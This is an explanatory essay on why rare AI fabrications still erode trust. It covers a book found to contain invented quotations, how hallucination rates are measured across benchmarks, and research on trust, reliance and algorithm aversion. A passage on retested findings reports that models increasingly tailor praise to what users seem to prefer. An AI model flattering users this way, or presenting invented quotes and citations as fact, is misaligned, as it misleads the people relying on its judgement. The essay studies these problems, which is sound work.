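# Why rare AI fabrications still damage trust as error rates fall

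## What error rates, trust and reliance mean

AI chatbots write text from patterns learned in training, and some of it is false. A fabrication is a false statement, quotation or source that an AI system invents and presents as fact. Researchers more often call it a hallucination. Fabrications have become rarer on most tests since chatbots came into wide use in late 2022, but they still do damage, and people's trust in chatbots has not simply risen as errors fell.

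In May 2026 Steven Rosenbaum published *The Future of Truth*, a book about AI and reality. Within days Benjamin Mullin, a reporter at the *New York Times*, asked where some of its quotations came from. One passage credited the technology journalist Kara Swisher with comparing a language model to a mirror. Swisher "never said that", according to the *Times* report excerpted in FlowingData's *Book about future of truth contains generated quotes* (2026). In *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm*, Rosenbaum (2026) counts 26 misattributed or synthetic quotes. The book had gone through five editorial rounds and more than 4,000 tracked changes. NDTV reported that Rosenbaum had used ChatGPT and Claude in the research, writing and editing. Organisers cancelled events, and a podcast he had already recorded never ran.

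Checking removed the conspicuous AI errors, such as web addresses that led nowhere, false DOI numbers (the identifiers of academic papers) and quotes with no source. Some of those that "read cleanly" got through. Rosenbaum has an obvious interest in describing the errors as hard to see, but any round of checking would produce this pattern, because checkers remove the easily spotted errors first and the rest are harder to find.

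An escaped error is one that passes the user's check and reaches whoever uses the work. How many errors escape depends partly on verification effort, which is how much time and trouble it takes to find out whether an output is correct. A dead link takes one click to discover. Checking a plausible remark by a living person means finding the original or asking, and Rosenbaum ended up texting Swisher to confirm the corrected quote. A working link is not enough to verify a statement, because the page may not contain it. Grounding is the support a statement has in the source the system cites for it.

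### One system, several error rates

To get an error rate from the count of 26, we have to divide it by a total. At least three totals are in common use: the number of claims a system makes, the number of answers it gives, and the number of questions it is asked. GPT-5, a 2025 model that OpenAI has since superseded, is a good example because many people measured its errors in different ways.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety document published with the model, defines a per-claim rate (the percentage of factual claims with a minor or major error) and a per-answer rate (the percentage of responses with at least one major error). On prompts typical of ChatGPT use, with web browsing on, the reasoning version of GPT-5 had a per-claim rate of 4.5% and a per-answer rate of 4.8%, according to the accompanying chart, *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*. The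 two rates measure different things, and it is a coincidence that they are close.

Even when few claims are wrong, many answers can contain an error. Suppose 1% of claims are wrong. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) already reported a lower rate than that for GPT-5.2 in five subject areas with browsing on. If errors are independent, an answer with 20 claims is entirely correct with probability 0.99^20, or about 0.82, so it contains at least one error about 18% of the time. In general, the chance of at least one error is 1 − (1 − p)^n, for an error rate p and n claims. At a 1% error rate, this chance passes one half at 69 claims and is about 98% for a manuscript with 400 claims.

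Real errors are not independent, though. A model that confuses two people with the same name will get the birthplace, employer and degree wrong together. Suppose 100 answers contain 20 claims each, and 20 of the 2,000 claims are wrong. Those errors could be spread across 20 answers or all fall in one, so an error rate of 1% per claim can mean that anywhere from 1% to 20% of answers contain an error. Assuming independence gives an estimate near the top of that range.

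For GPT-5, the formula predicts a much higher error rate than OpenAI measured. The model's answers contained about 7.5 claims on average, so at an error rate of 4.5% per claim, roughly 29% of answers should have had at least one error, but OpenAI found errors in only 4.8%. Much of the gap probably comes from how errors were defined, since the per-answer figure leaves out minor ones. Errors clustering in the same answers may explain some of the rest, but the published figures don't show how much each contributes.

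Error rates also depend on whether the model can search the web. LongFact is a test that asks for detailed answers about concepts or about specific objects such as people and places. Human Progress' *OpenAI's GPT-5 hallucinates less than previous models do* reports that GPT-5 got 0.8% of claims wrong on the object questions with browsing. OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* gives a rate of 1.4% without it. GPT-5 invented or garbled a much larger share of citations, 39%, when it had no internet access, according to Human Progress.

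An error rate also depends on how it counts abstentions, responses in which the system declines to answer or says it does not know. OpenAI tested the reasoning version of GPT-5 and the smaller gpt-5-thinking-mini on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, without web access. The smaller model answered 26% of all the questions wrongly, against 40% for the larger one, but only because it abstained on about 52% of them, against 5%. Of the questions each model attempted, the smaller one got 54% wrong and the larger one 42%.

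Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, use yet another denominator. They put 6,000 hard questions on 42 topics to models without web access or other tools, and told the models to answer only if confident. Their hallucination rate is

wrong answers ÷ (partly right answers + wrong answers + abstentions).

The hallucination rate excludes fully correct answers. GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, tied for the best accuracy of any model, 39%, and had a hallucination rate of 81%. This means that it gave a wrong answer, when it could have abstained, on 81% of the questions it failed to get fully right. Those wrong answers made up about 49% of all questions, not 81%. The measure tests model calibration, the agreement between a model's confidence (stated or internal) and how often it is right.

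| What is counted as wrong for GPT-5 | Web access | Rate | Source of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims, typical ChatGPT prompts | on | 4.5% | OpenAI |
| Answers with a major error, same prompts | on | 4.8% | OpenAI |
| Claims about specific objects (LongFact) | on | 0.8% | Human Progress |
| Claims about specific objects (LongFact) | off | 1.4% | OpenAI |
| Citations | off | 39% | Human Progress |
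| All SimpleQA questions | off | 40% | OpenAI |
| SimpleQA questions attempted | off | 42% | OpenAI |
| All AA-Omniscience questions | off | 49% | Jackson and colleagues |
| AA-Omniscience questions not fully right | off | 81% | Jackson and colleagues |

Most of these tests also count any factual error, whether a wrong date or an invented source, so none of them measures fabrication alone.

### Trust and reliance

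Trust is a user's belief that a system will give correct and useful output. Reliance is whether the user accepts, checks or rejects that output. A user's reliance may not match their trust, which matters because surveys mostly measure trust, while the harm comes through reliance.

The standard account, Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004), is older than chatbots. It reviews research on how people work with automated equipment such as autopilots and factory controllers, and defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the person is uncertain and vulnerable. In their account, beliefs about the machine shape trust, trust shapes what the person intends to do, and the intention shapes the action. Other factors, such as workload and the person's confidence in their own skill, also intervene, so trust "guides, but does not completely determine,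 reliance". An operator may trust an aid and still leave it off because there is no time to engage it or because doing so is more trouble than it's worth. Conversely, someone who doubts a chatbot's summary may send it anyway if a deadline is ten minutes away.

*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) measured both people's reliance on AI and their opinions of it. The researchers showed 577 US adults an AI tool attempting ten diagrams, with one, three or five failures. Participants then bid part of a cash allowance for the chance to use the tool on tasks that paid 50 cents for a success. The average bid, which measured reliance, fell from 27 cents after one failure to 24 after three and 21 after five. Whether the failures came on easy or hard diagrams made no significant difference to the bids, but in a questionnaire, participants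 expected AI to be less useful after failures on easy diagrams than after failures on hard ones. This illustrates how opinion can shift without a detectable shift in behaviour, but does not prove it, because the effect was small and the questionnaire was a secondary measure.

Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches what a system can do, which in practice means how reliable it is on the task at hand. Overtrust is trust that exceeds the system's capability, and it leads people to misuse the system. For example, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Distrust is trust that falls short of the system's capability, and it leads to disuse, as when paper mill operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

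Their account also includes resolution and specificity. Resolution is how precisely a user's trust varies with a system's capability. A user who trusts a system that is right 80% of the time about as much as one that is right 99% of the time has poor resolution. Specificity is whether trust attaches to a particular function at a particular moment or to the system as a whole. For chatbots, specificity seems harder to achieve than resolution because a single model's error rates vary so widely. A user with one level of trust in GPT-5 would have trusted it too much for citations without web access, or too little for facts about places with web access, and quite possibly both.

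People do try to allow for errors. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025) surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, for *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*. One participant reported trusting ChatGPT's information completely where a mistake would be harmless and "more like 70-80%" where it had to be correct. The researchers treat such answers as calibration, but higher stakes don't make the system less accurate. Although the participant spoke of trust, the answer is closer to a sensible rule for how much to rely on the system.

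Crossing what the system produced with what the user did gives four outcomes:

| | User accepts the output | User rejects the output |
|---|---|---|
| **Output is right** | Appropriate reliance: the user gains correct work | Underreliance: the user loses correct work |
| **Output is wrong** | Overreliance: the error escapes | Appropriate rejection: the user stops the error |

A user with calibrated trust can still accept false claims or reject true ones. Someone who correctly believes that 99% of a system's claims are right still doesn't know which of the next hundred will be wrong. Accepting them all lets one error through on average, and rejecting them all discards 99 correct claims. To do better, the user needs some sign of which claims are doubtful or has to check the claims.

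Researchers have named several ways in which people rely on a system when it is wrong or reject it when it is right. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of seeking and weighing evidence oneself. It produces errors of omission, where the user misses a problem because the aid did not flag it, as when an editor passes an invented quotation that the checking software left unmarked. It also produces errors of commission, where the user follows wrong advice, as when a lawyer files a case that a chatbot made up. Automation complacency is reduced monitoring of a system that has usually worked, and the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) found it in experts as well as novices. In algorithm aversion, by contrast, people abandon an algorithm after seeing it err, even when it outperforms the human alternative.

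### The puzzle

Fewer fabrications may not bring less damage or more trust, or make that trust better deserved. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) warns that hallucinations can become more dangerous as models become more truthful, because users build up trust on subjects they know something about. Presumably they then extend that trust to subjects where they can't spot a mistake. Other users see one invented source and dismiss a system that is right nearly all the time. People also still lose court cases, jobs and reputations over single fabrications.

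Four main explanations are possible, and they can all be true at once, for different users and tasks. Users may overreact to the errors they see, so one vivid fabrication outweighs a long run of correct answers. They may stop checking once errors become rare, so a larger share of the remaining errors goes unnoticed. Their caution may be reasonable even at a low error rate, because the errors are seriously harmful and hard to find. Total harm can also grow while the error rate falls, if people increase their use of the systems, or move to more serious work, faster than the systems improve.

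## How far error rates have fallen and what users report

OpenAI's models make far fewer factual errors than they did in early 2025. In OpenAI's August 2025 test on typical ChatGPT prompts, the reasoning version of GPT-5 got 4.5% of its claims wrong, compared with 12.7% for its predecessor, o3. The share of answers with at least one major error fell even more, from 22.0% to 4.8%.

Most people probably saw a smaller improvement. In the same test, gpt-5-main, ChatGPT's quicker model that answers without long reasoning, got 9.6% of claims wrong, against 12.9% for GPT-4o, which it replaced. The share of answers with a major error fell from 20.6% to 11.6%. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a safety report on models released in August 2026, the lowest reasoning settings account for "the vast majority of usage". If that was already true in 2025, the typical user went from getting a major error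 in about one answer in five to about one in nine.

### Harder prompts in 2026

OpenAI's 2026 results come from harder prompts. *GPT-5.5 Instant* (2026), the May announcement of a new default model for ChatGPT, gives results for high-stakes questions in areas such as medicine, law and finance, and for conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. The August report adds a set of fact-heavy conversations. *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers only flagged conversations.

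| Newer model | Compared with | Prompts | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking (August 2025) | o3 | typical traffic | wrong claims down 65%, answers with a major error down 78% |
| gpt-5-main (August 2025) | GPT-4o | typical traffic | wrong claims down 26%, answers with a major error down 44% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant (May 2026) | GPT-5.3 Instant | high-stakes | 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims |
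| GPT-5.5 Instant (May 2026) | GPT-5.3 Instant | flagged by users | 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (August 2026) | GPT-5.5 Instant | high-stakes, flagged and fact-heavy | error rates down about 60% on each set |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (August 2026) | GPT-5.5 Instant | high-stakes | error rates down over 60% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (August 2026) | GPT-5.5 Instant | flagged and fact-heavy | error rates down about 30% |
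| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | GPT-5.6 Sol | flagged by users | "substantially fewer factual errors" |
| GPT-6 Sol and Luna (September 2026) | GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna | flagged by users | "substantially fewer factual errors" |

OpenAI chose the prompts behind the 2026 rows because models are especially likely to get them wrong, and it warns that the error rates on them don't reflect everyday use of ChatGPT. So multiplying the 4.5% from August 2025 by the later reductions wouldn't give a current error rate. It makes more sense to combine results from the same kind of prompt. If OpenAI used the same prompts and grading both times, falls of 52.5% and then 60% on high-stakes questions would leave 19% (0.475 × 0.4) of the errors that GPT-5.3 Instant made.

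Part of the drop in the May figures could come from GPT-5.5 Instant making fewer claims overall. OpenAI describes the model's answers as tighter than its predecessor's, and "52.5% fewer hallucinated claims" could refer to the number of hallucinated claims rather than their share of all claims. The August tests avoid this problem because they measure both the share of claims with an error and the share of answers with at least one.

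The flagged conversations also favour newer models, because each one was included for a mistake that an older model made. Suppose two models each make mistakes in 10% of conversations, independently of each other. In the conversations where the first model made a mistake, the second will get about 90% right, so it will look much better even though the two are equally accurate. The real effect is weaker, because an older model doesn't repeat every mistake when OpenAI runs it again. This effect also can't explain most of GPT-5.6 Sol's improvement, which was about as large on the two sets that OpenAI did not draw from users' error reports. There is no such comparison for GPT-6, so it is harder to tell how much of its gain would carry over to other prompts.

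### Wrong answers and abstentions

A model can also make fewer false claims by declining to answer more often. The AA-Omniscience hallucination rate takes abstentions into account. Artificial Analysis, the benchmarking company that runs the test, still uses Jackson and colleagues' formula on its current results page, *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026). The formula divides the number of wrong answers by the number of responses that weren't fully correct.

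This rate is easy to misread because it is a share of the questions a model didn't get fully right, not of all questions. A model with 68.4% accuracy and a 70% hallucination rate didn't get 31.6% of the questions fully right. It answered 70% of those wrongly, or about 22% of all questions. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, mistakenly describes the rate as "incorrect answers divided by total answers". It gives Gemini 3 Pro Preview, a Google model, 54% accuracy and an 88% hallucination rate. Those can't both be shares of all answers, because they add up to 142%. With the correct formula, the model answered about 40% of all questions wrongly, less than half of what the article implies.

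Scores on the test have risen quickly. When the test launched, the best accuracy was 39%, and all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one (Artificial Analysis, 2025). In a later Artificial Analysis snapshot, Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 56%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 now leads with 79%, even though Artificial Analysis has since removed questions that had become too easy.

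Claude Fable 5.2 also has the best net score, 67. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so the model must have answered about 12% of all questions wrongly, compared with about 49% for GPT-5 a year earlier. Its hallucination rate is still about 57%, against 81% for GPT-5, because wrong answers make up more than half of the 21% of questions it didn't get right. The share of all questions answered wrongly fell by three quarters while the hallucination rate fell by less than a third, so someone who follows only the hallucination rate would miss most of the improvement.

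Two Google models, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, have the lowest hallucination rates, at 4%. Whatever their accuracy, they answered at most 4% of all questions wrongly. But a model doesn't need to know much to have a low rate. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, comes next at 8%, presumably because it abstains on most of the questions it can't answer.

### Which weaknesses have faded

Invented references were one of the first fabrications to become notorious, and the best current models rarely produce them. In 2023, Walters and Wilder asked ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, to write short literature reviews and found that 55% of the works it cited did not exist. In *The shelf life of LLM findings* (2026), Queen and Zou sent the same prompts to GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Both rarely invented citations, though some other models still invent them.

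This was one of 50 widely cited findings about language models that Queen and Zou of Stanford University retested. They used 20 models from eight developers, released between July 2024 and September 2026. For each finding, they fitted a trend line to the effect size across release dates. They called a finding expired if the line had dropped to a fifth of the original effect or less by the end of September 2026. They found that 22 findings had expired, 17 had weakened, 8 had persisted and 3 had grown stronger.

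A weakness is labeled expired based on the trend across models, so it can still be severe in an individual model. Someone who uses such a model may get as many fake references as people did in 2023.

Some kinds of fabrication have been harder to reduce than others. Models still invent names of software packages and hallucinate in niche subjects, although less than before. Errors in niche subjects are worrying because few users know enough to notice them, and few pages exist to check them against. A user who judges a chatbot by its answers on popular topics will probably overestimate its accuracy on niche ones.

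The three findings that grew stronger have little to do with invented facts. Models now favour their own output more when they act as judges, tailor their praise more to what the user seems to prefer, and pick random numbers less evenly. The tailored praise could still mislead people. A writer who tells a chatbot that they love their draft may get praise the draft doesn't deserve, and a test that counts false claims wouldn't detect this.

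Queen and Zou found that most of the 50 findings had weakened substantially or stopped holding within 15 months of publication, so people's knowledge of AI errors goes out of date quickly. Someone who learned in 2023 that ChatGPT invents half its references, and has avoided it for research since, made a sensible decision then but is now relying on a figure that is wrong for the leading models.

### What users say about errors

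The most detailed survey of how the public sees these errors is *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Google and the Ad Council Research Institute. They surveyed 1,503 people in the US, matched to the census on age, gender, race, region and income. About 63% used generative AI at least rarely. Only 11% found its results very trustworthy, although more people called them trustworthy than untrustworthy. When asked how often AI makes mistakes, 70% said sometimes, often or very often, 18% rarely and 2% never.

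Kelley and colleagues ran the survey in May 2025, three months before GPT-5 came out, when about a fifth of GPT-4o's answers to typical prompts contained a major error. The 70% were right about the models of the time, and the fifth of respondents who thought mistakes were rare or nonexistent were too optimistic. The survey can't show that trust has lagged behind falling error rates, because most of the improvements described above came after it.

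Respondents who were very familiar with generative AI had 2.6 times the odds of saying that it often makes mistakes, compared with those who weren't familiar with it. They also had 2.3 times the odds of trusting its results highly, although that estimate is imprecise. Perceived usefulness was much more strongly associated with trust. People who found AI very or extremely useful had 21 times the odds of high trust, compared with people who didn't find it useful. A one-off survey can't show whether usefulness leads to trust or trust makes people see AI as useful. Many people seem to think that a tool can often be wrong and still be worth trusting for their own purposes.

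Kelley and colleagues also asked an open question about whether, why and how people check AI results. Of the 890 usable answers, 75% described checking at least sometimes, and 13% said they always check. About 24% rarely or never did. The share who actually check is probably lower, because asking people why and how they check makes it slightly awkward to admit that they don't. Only a quarter mentioned comparing results with other sources, such as a web search. Others just read the output, which can catch an odd tone or an irrelevant answer but not a plausible invention.

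About 11% said they check when a result looks suspicious, seems absurd or contradicts what they already know. This saves time but catches only obvious errors. Kelley and colleagues warn that such users may skip checking when the remaining mistakes are hard to spot. Rosenbaum's invented quotations read cleanly, so they would have passed this test.

Other respondents had stopped checking after long experience with AI, or thought they didn't need to because it draws on the whole internet. Some used it only for entertainment or other unimportant tasks, where not checking is reasonable. Several objected that checking uses up the time that AI saves them.

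The researchers then showed people sample notices and asked them to highlight the phrases they found helpful or unhelpful. General warnings did badly. "AI can make mistakes" got 1.5 helpful marks for each unhelpful one, compared with 4 for "Verify the results" in the same notice. Most respondents already knew that AI makes mistakes, so they learned nothing from the warning that they could act on. Some wanted to know how to check quickly, and others asked how often AI is wrong and which subjects are more reliable. OpenAI's recent test results don't show how often AI is wrong in general, because they come from prompts that are unusually hard for models.

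Surveys that ask whether people have ever seen an AI error are even harder to interpret. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, surveyed 70 clinicians in 15 specialties and found that 91.8% had come across a medical hallucination and almost 85% thought such errors could harm patients. The first figure would be likely even with a low error rate. If 1% of answers contain an error, and errors are independent, someone who reads 250 answers has a 92% chance (1 − 0.99^250) of getting at least one. Because the question covers all of a person's past use, this kind of figure tends to rise as people use AI more, even while the error rate falls.

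### Trust and use over time

People have kept taking up AI despite their doubts. Kelley and colleagues cite two US polls by Ipsos in which the share of respondents who said they never used AI tools fell from 26% in November 2025 to 17% in April 2026. Ipsos also found that nervousness about AI has grown around the world since ChatGPT came out.

But people can be nervous about AI without distrusting its answers. Many worry about jobs, creativity or the environment, and better accuracy would do little to reassure them. In a June 2025 Pew Research Center survey, only 3% of US adults said they rated AI's risks to society very high because of its mistakes, including hallucinations. Attitudes toward AI could therefore worsen while trust in its accuracy grows, or the reverse.

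In another Pew survey, most US adults had seen AI summaries in search results, and 46% of those who had didn't trust them. This is one of the clearest cases of people seeing AI output without trusting it, but they don't choose to see a summary that appears above their search results, so seeing one is little evidence that they rely on it.

The gap between use and trust is fairly easy to explain at work, where using AI is more often a choice and people can benefit from its speed without trusting its output. Of the US workers who used AI chatbots, 40% told Pew that the chatbots were extremely or very helpful for working faster, but only 29% said the same about the quality of their work. Someone can use AI every day for quick first drafts, distrust what it writes and correct it afterwards. Rising use would be evidence of misplaced trust only if people were also accepting more output without checking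 it, which usage figures don't measure.

To find out whether trust follows accuracy, researchers would have to survey the same people before and after the models improve. Kelley and colleagues surveyed people only once, and the Ipsos figures are percentages from two dates, which can't show how any one person's view changed.

The difference matters because the group of users keeps changing. Kelley and colleagues found the least trust among people who don't use AI, so new users may well be more sceptical than existing ones. Suppose 63 of 100 people use AI and 40 of those users (63.5%) trust it. If ten more people start using it and only two of them trust it, the share of users who trust it falls by about six percentage points, to 42 out of 73 (57.5%), even though nobody has changed their mind.

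## The case that users overreact to visible errors

Researchers can measure how errors affect trust by running an experiment in which some people see errors and others don't, which a one-off survey can't do. Psychologists ran such experiments long before chatbots existed, and several found that people lost more trust in a machine than its errors warranted.

### Algorithm aversion

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, reported five studies in which 2,367 people chose whether to bet on a statistical model or a human forecaster. In the first study, 361 participants acted as admissions officers and predicted business students' class rank from their application files. The model used the same information. Some participants first saw 15 of the model's forecasts with the true results, some made 15 forecasts of their own and learned how they had done, some did both, and some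 did neither. They all then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine their pay for ten more students, at a dollar for each forecast within five percentiles of the truth.

The model was the better choice in every study. Human forecasts had 15–29% more error than the model's on the student task, and 90–97% more on a second task, ranking US states by airline passengers. But people who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to bet on it than people who hadn't. Seeing a human get forecasts wrong did not make people significantly less likely to bet on the human. Of the participants who saw both, 83% saw the model do better, and even they tended to choose it less often than people who knew nothing about its record. This difference was statistically significant in three of the four studies that allow the comparison.

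Participants were right to lose confidence in the model, though. Judging by the bonuses it would have earned, it came within five percentiles of the truth only about 18% of the time. People who hadn't seen its forecasts guessed it would do so about 47% of the time. Those who had seen only the model's forecasts guessed 28%, which was still too high but much closer.

People misjudged how the model compared with humans. Those who saw both sets of forecasts guessed that the model would be close 37% of the time and that they themselves would be close 32% of the time (the true figure for humans was about 14%). Even by their own estimates the model was more accurate, yet across the studies people who had seen it perform mostly bet on the human. This is good evidence that people hold machines to a harsher standard, but weaker evidence about rare errors, because the model missed its target four times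 in five.

One explanation is that people expect machines to be nearly perfect, so they notice and remember each error. Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003), in *The role of trust in automation reliance*, had students use an automated aid to look for a camouflaged soldier in pictures of terrain. The students trusted the aid at first, but after seeing it make mistakes they distrusted even reliable versions of it. Telling them why the aid might err raised their trust again, even when the aid didn't deserve it. Dietvorst and colleagues also found that people with no experience of the airline task expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, when it ranked only six correctly.

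This explanation fits chatbots less well. Most people in Kelley and colleagues' survey already expected generative AI to make mistakes, so they should be less shocked to find one.

There is also evidence that people prefer algorithms. In 2019 Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported six experiments on what they called algorithm appreciation. People making estimates and forecasts followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. The preference was weaker when people chose between the algorithm's estimate and their own, and among people who made forecasts for a living.

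The two sets of results are compatible, because Logg and colleagues' participants had not watched the algorithm fail. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants also had more confidence in the model than in human forecasts until they saw it perform. A chatbot user who has not yet noticed a fabrication is in much the same position and may therefore trust the system too much, but might trust it too little after noticing one.

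Chatbot users can also edit what they get. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), a follow-up by Dietvorst and colleagues, reported that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly. So an error may put people off less in a draft they can correct than in a forecast they can't change.

### Confidently wrong answers

*A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment that was closer to using a chatbot. Participants went through 60 questions, each shown with a simulated AI system's answer and its confidence as a percentage. They judged whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on that judgement, and then learned the result. The questions had fictional premises, so participants couldn't know or look up the answers, and the confidence figure was their main guide.

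On ordinary questions, the system was right 70% of the time, and its stated confidence was a good guide to whether it was right, at 45–85% for right answers and 20–55% for wrong ones. A control group of 39 people saw only ordinary questions. Another group of 30 saw ten ordinary questions, then five that the system got wrong with 70–100% confidence, then 45 more ordinary ones.

People who saw the five confident errors later bet about 5 cents on average, compared with 7 cents in the control group. They also earned less, 4.0 cents per question instead of 5.2. Seeing five correct answers given with low confidence lowered bets less, and those participants earned 4.2 cents per question.

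Dhuliawala and colleagues then varied the number of confident errors. The earnings in the table are totals from question 19 onwards.

| Confident errors | Average bet, to question 40 | Average bet, after question 40 | Judgements right, to question 40 | Judgements right, after question 40 | Earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6¢ | 6.8¢ | 92% | 92% | 207¢ |
| 1 | 6.2¢ | 6.4¢ | 87% | 88% | 188¢ |
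| 3 | 5.9¢ | 5.9¢ | 84% | 82% | 193¢ |
| 5 | 5.4¢ | 5.3¢ | 86% | 90% | 158¢ |
| 7 | 5.5¢ | 5.5¢ | 80% | 86% | 147¢ |
| 9 | 5.6¢ | 5.8¢ | 72% | 84% | 118¢ |

After participants had seen five confident errors, their bets did not recover. By question 40, they had seen 25 ordinary questions since the last confident error, and they still bet 5.3 cents for the rest of the session. But by then they judged 90% of the answers correctly, close to the control group's 92%. A correct judgement won as much as a wrong one lost, so anyone who was right more than half the time would have gained, on average, by betting the full 10 cents. Even the control group bet too little by that standard, and participants who had seen five confident errors bet about a fifth less than the control group.

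The initial drop in bets looks reasonable, and only its persistence looks like an overreaction. In the first ten questions, a typical participant would have seen two or three right answers with a confidence of 70% or more. The next five answers all had confidence that high, and all were wrong, so anyone keeping count would have concluded that high confidence was a bad sign. Over the remaining 45 questions, the same participant would have seen about a dozen more high-confidence answers, all of them right.

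A single confident error lowered bets by much less, an estimated half a cent, which was not statistically significant. Only 27 people were in that group, so a small effect could easily have gone undetected. Still, this condition most resembles a rare fabrication, and it gives the overreaction explanation the least support. If 1% of answers are wrong and errors are independent, five wrong answers in a row will almost never happen. They are more likely when someone asks a series of questions about a subject the model often gets wrong.

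Distrust also spread from one kind of question to another. In a version that mixed trivia with mathematics, the confident errors came in only one subject. Bets fell by 0.94 cents in that subject and by 0.53 cents in the other, more than half as much. In Lee and See's terms, participants' trust had limited specificity. A user who catches a chatbot inventing a citation may likewise doubt its arithmetic or summaries, even if it is much more reliable at those.

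Trust can recover when the errors stop. *The More You Know* (2019) reports an experiment on highly automated driving in which malfunctions and moments when the driver had to take over reduced trust only temporarily. Trust returned as people kept using the system without errors, and telling drivers about the system beforehand prevented the dip. Dhuliawala and colleagues' participants never had a stretch without errors, because the system kept getting 30% of ordinary questions wrong. The average session also lasted less than seven minutes, and the researchers suggest that the longer gaps between real uses might dampen mistrust.

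### How much the asymmetry explains

In 1993 the psychologist Paul Slovic argued that trust is much easier to destroy than to create, which he called the asymmetry principle. His research on nuclear power found that bad events lowered people's trust far more than good events raised it. One reason he gave is that people notice failures, which are definite events, more than they notice another day of safe operation. Another is that distrust keeps people away from experiences that might correct it.

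Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, found the same pattern in a survey of 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey found it with an automated aid for diagnosing faults, whose failures affected trust more than its correct recommendations did. But *New Information and Social Trust* (2002), which reported two surveys about nuclear power and the food supply, found evidence that people's initial trust matters too, not only the type of news.

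A simple calculation shows how far asymmetry can go towards explaining distrust of a system that is rarely wrong. Suppose each correct answer adds 1 unit of trust and each confident error removes 20. If a share p of answers contains such an error, the average change per answer is

(1 − p) − 20p = 1 − 21p.

If each correct answer adds one unit of trust and each error removes 20, trust rises whenever fewer than 1 in 21 answers (4.8%) contain an error. At an error rate of 1%, a user's trust rises by 79 units over 100 answers. For trust to fall at that rate, an error would have to remove more than 99 times as much trust as a correct answer adds.

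An error also lowers trust only if the user notices it, because an unnoticed error looks like a correct answer and raises trust. If 11.6% of answers contained a major error, as OpenAI found for gpt-5-main, users who caught every error would lose trust quickly, but users who missed three out of five would still gain trust.

So asymmetry alone can't explain why someone would distrust a system that errs 1% of the time, but other people's bad experiences might. Suppose that hearing about someone else's fabricated court case also lowers trust by 20 units. One such story for every 25 answers would then cancel out the trust gained from the user's own experience. That is one story every five weeks for someone who asks five questions a week, but two a day for someone who asks 50 a day. This would help explain why Kelley and colleagues found the least trust among people who don't use AI, although people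 who distrust AI are also less likely to start using it.

The calculation also assumes that people keep using the system, but an early error could drive some of them away. Suppose a new user starts with 10 units of trust and gives up at zero. An error in any of the first 11 answers would make that person leave, and at an error rate of 1% this would happen to about one new user in ten. They would never see the long run of correct answers that might have changed their minds. A survey of current users would miss them and would show average trust continuing to rise.

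### Which errors cost the most trust

The calculation counts all errors equally, but people tend to judge what a machine can do by what they can do themselves, so a mistake on something easy can make them doubt everything else it does. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (Müller, 2025) cites 2006 experiments by Madhavan and colleagues in which people used an automated aid to find targets. People distrusted the aid and underestimated its reliability when it failed on targets they could easily spot themselves.

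Müller's own three experiments asked participants to rate a simulated AI system that highlighted anyone it detected near railway tracks. It sometimes missed people who were hard to see, because they were far away or partly hidden, and sometimes missed people in plain sight. The plausibility of a mistake influenced the ratings, but where people were in relation to the tracks mattered most. Participants were therefore partly rating the system on how well it assessed danger, although the instructions had said explicitly that it could not do this and only had to detect people.

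Such ratings are misleading as a measure of detection accuracy, but an operator deciding whether to use the system has good reason to care more about a missed person on the tracks than about one on the platform. Chatbot users probably make a similar distinction. An invented court case is likely to damage trust more than a wrong release date for a film, although most tests count each as one error.

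Anthis and colleagues expected an AI diagram tool's failures on easy tasks to reduce reliance more than its failures on hard ones, but their experiment found no statistically significant difference. The average bid to use the tool was 23 cents after failures on the simplest diagrams and 25 cents after failures on the most complex ones.

In an exploratory analysis, people who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI did bid significantly less after five failures if the failures had been on easy diagrams. People who follow AI more closely may have got used to systems that do hard things well and easy things badly.

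The result may also differ from the 2006 one because the errors were easy to predict. Anthis and colleagues' participants saw the diagrams in order of difficulty, or in reverse order, and then got a summary of the results. Whether the tool failed on the simple diagrams or the complex ones, the pattern was fairly easy to see. The researchers suggest that people may accept a machine with unhumanlike weaknesses as long as they know what those weaknesses are. People rely on calculators, for example, even though a calculator can't understand a sentence. This result may not apply to fabrications, which are harder to predict because an invented quotation can appear between two real ones.

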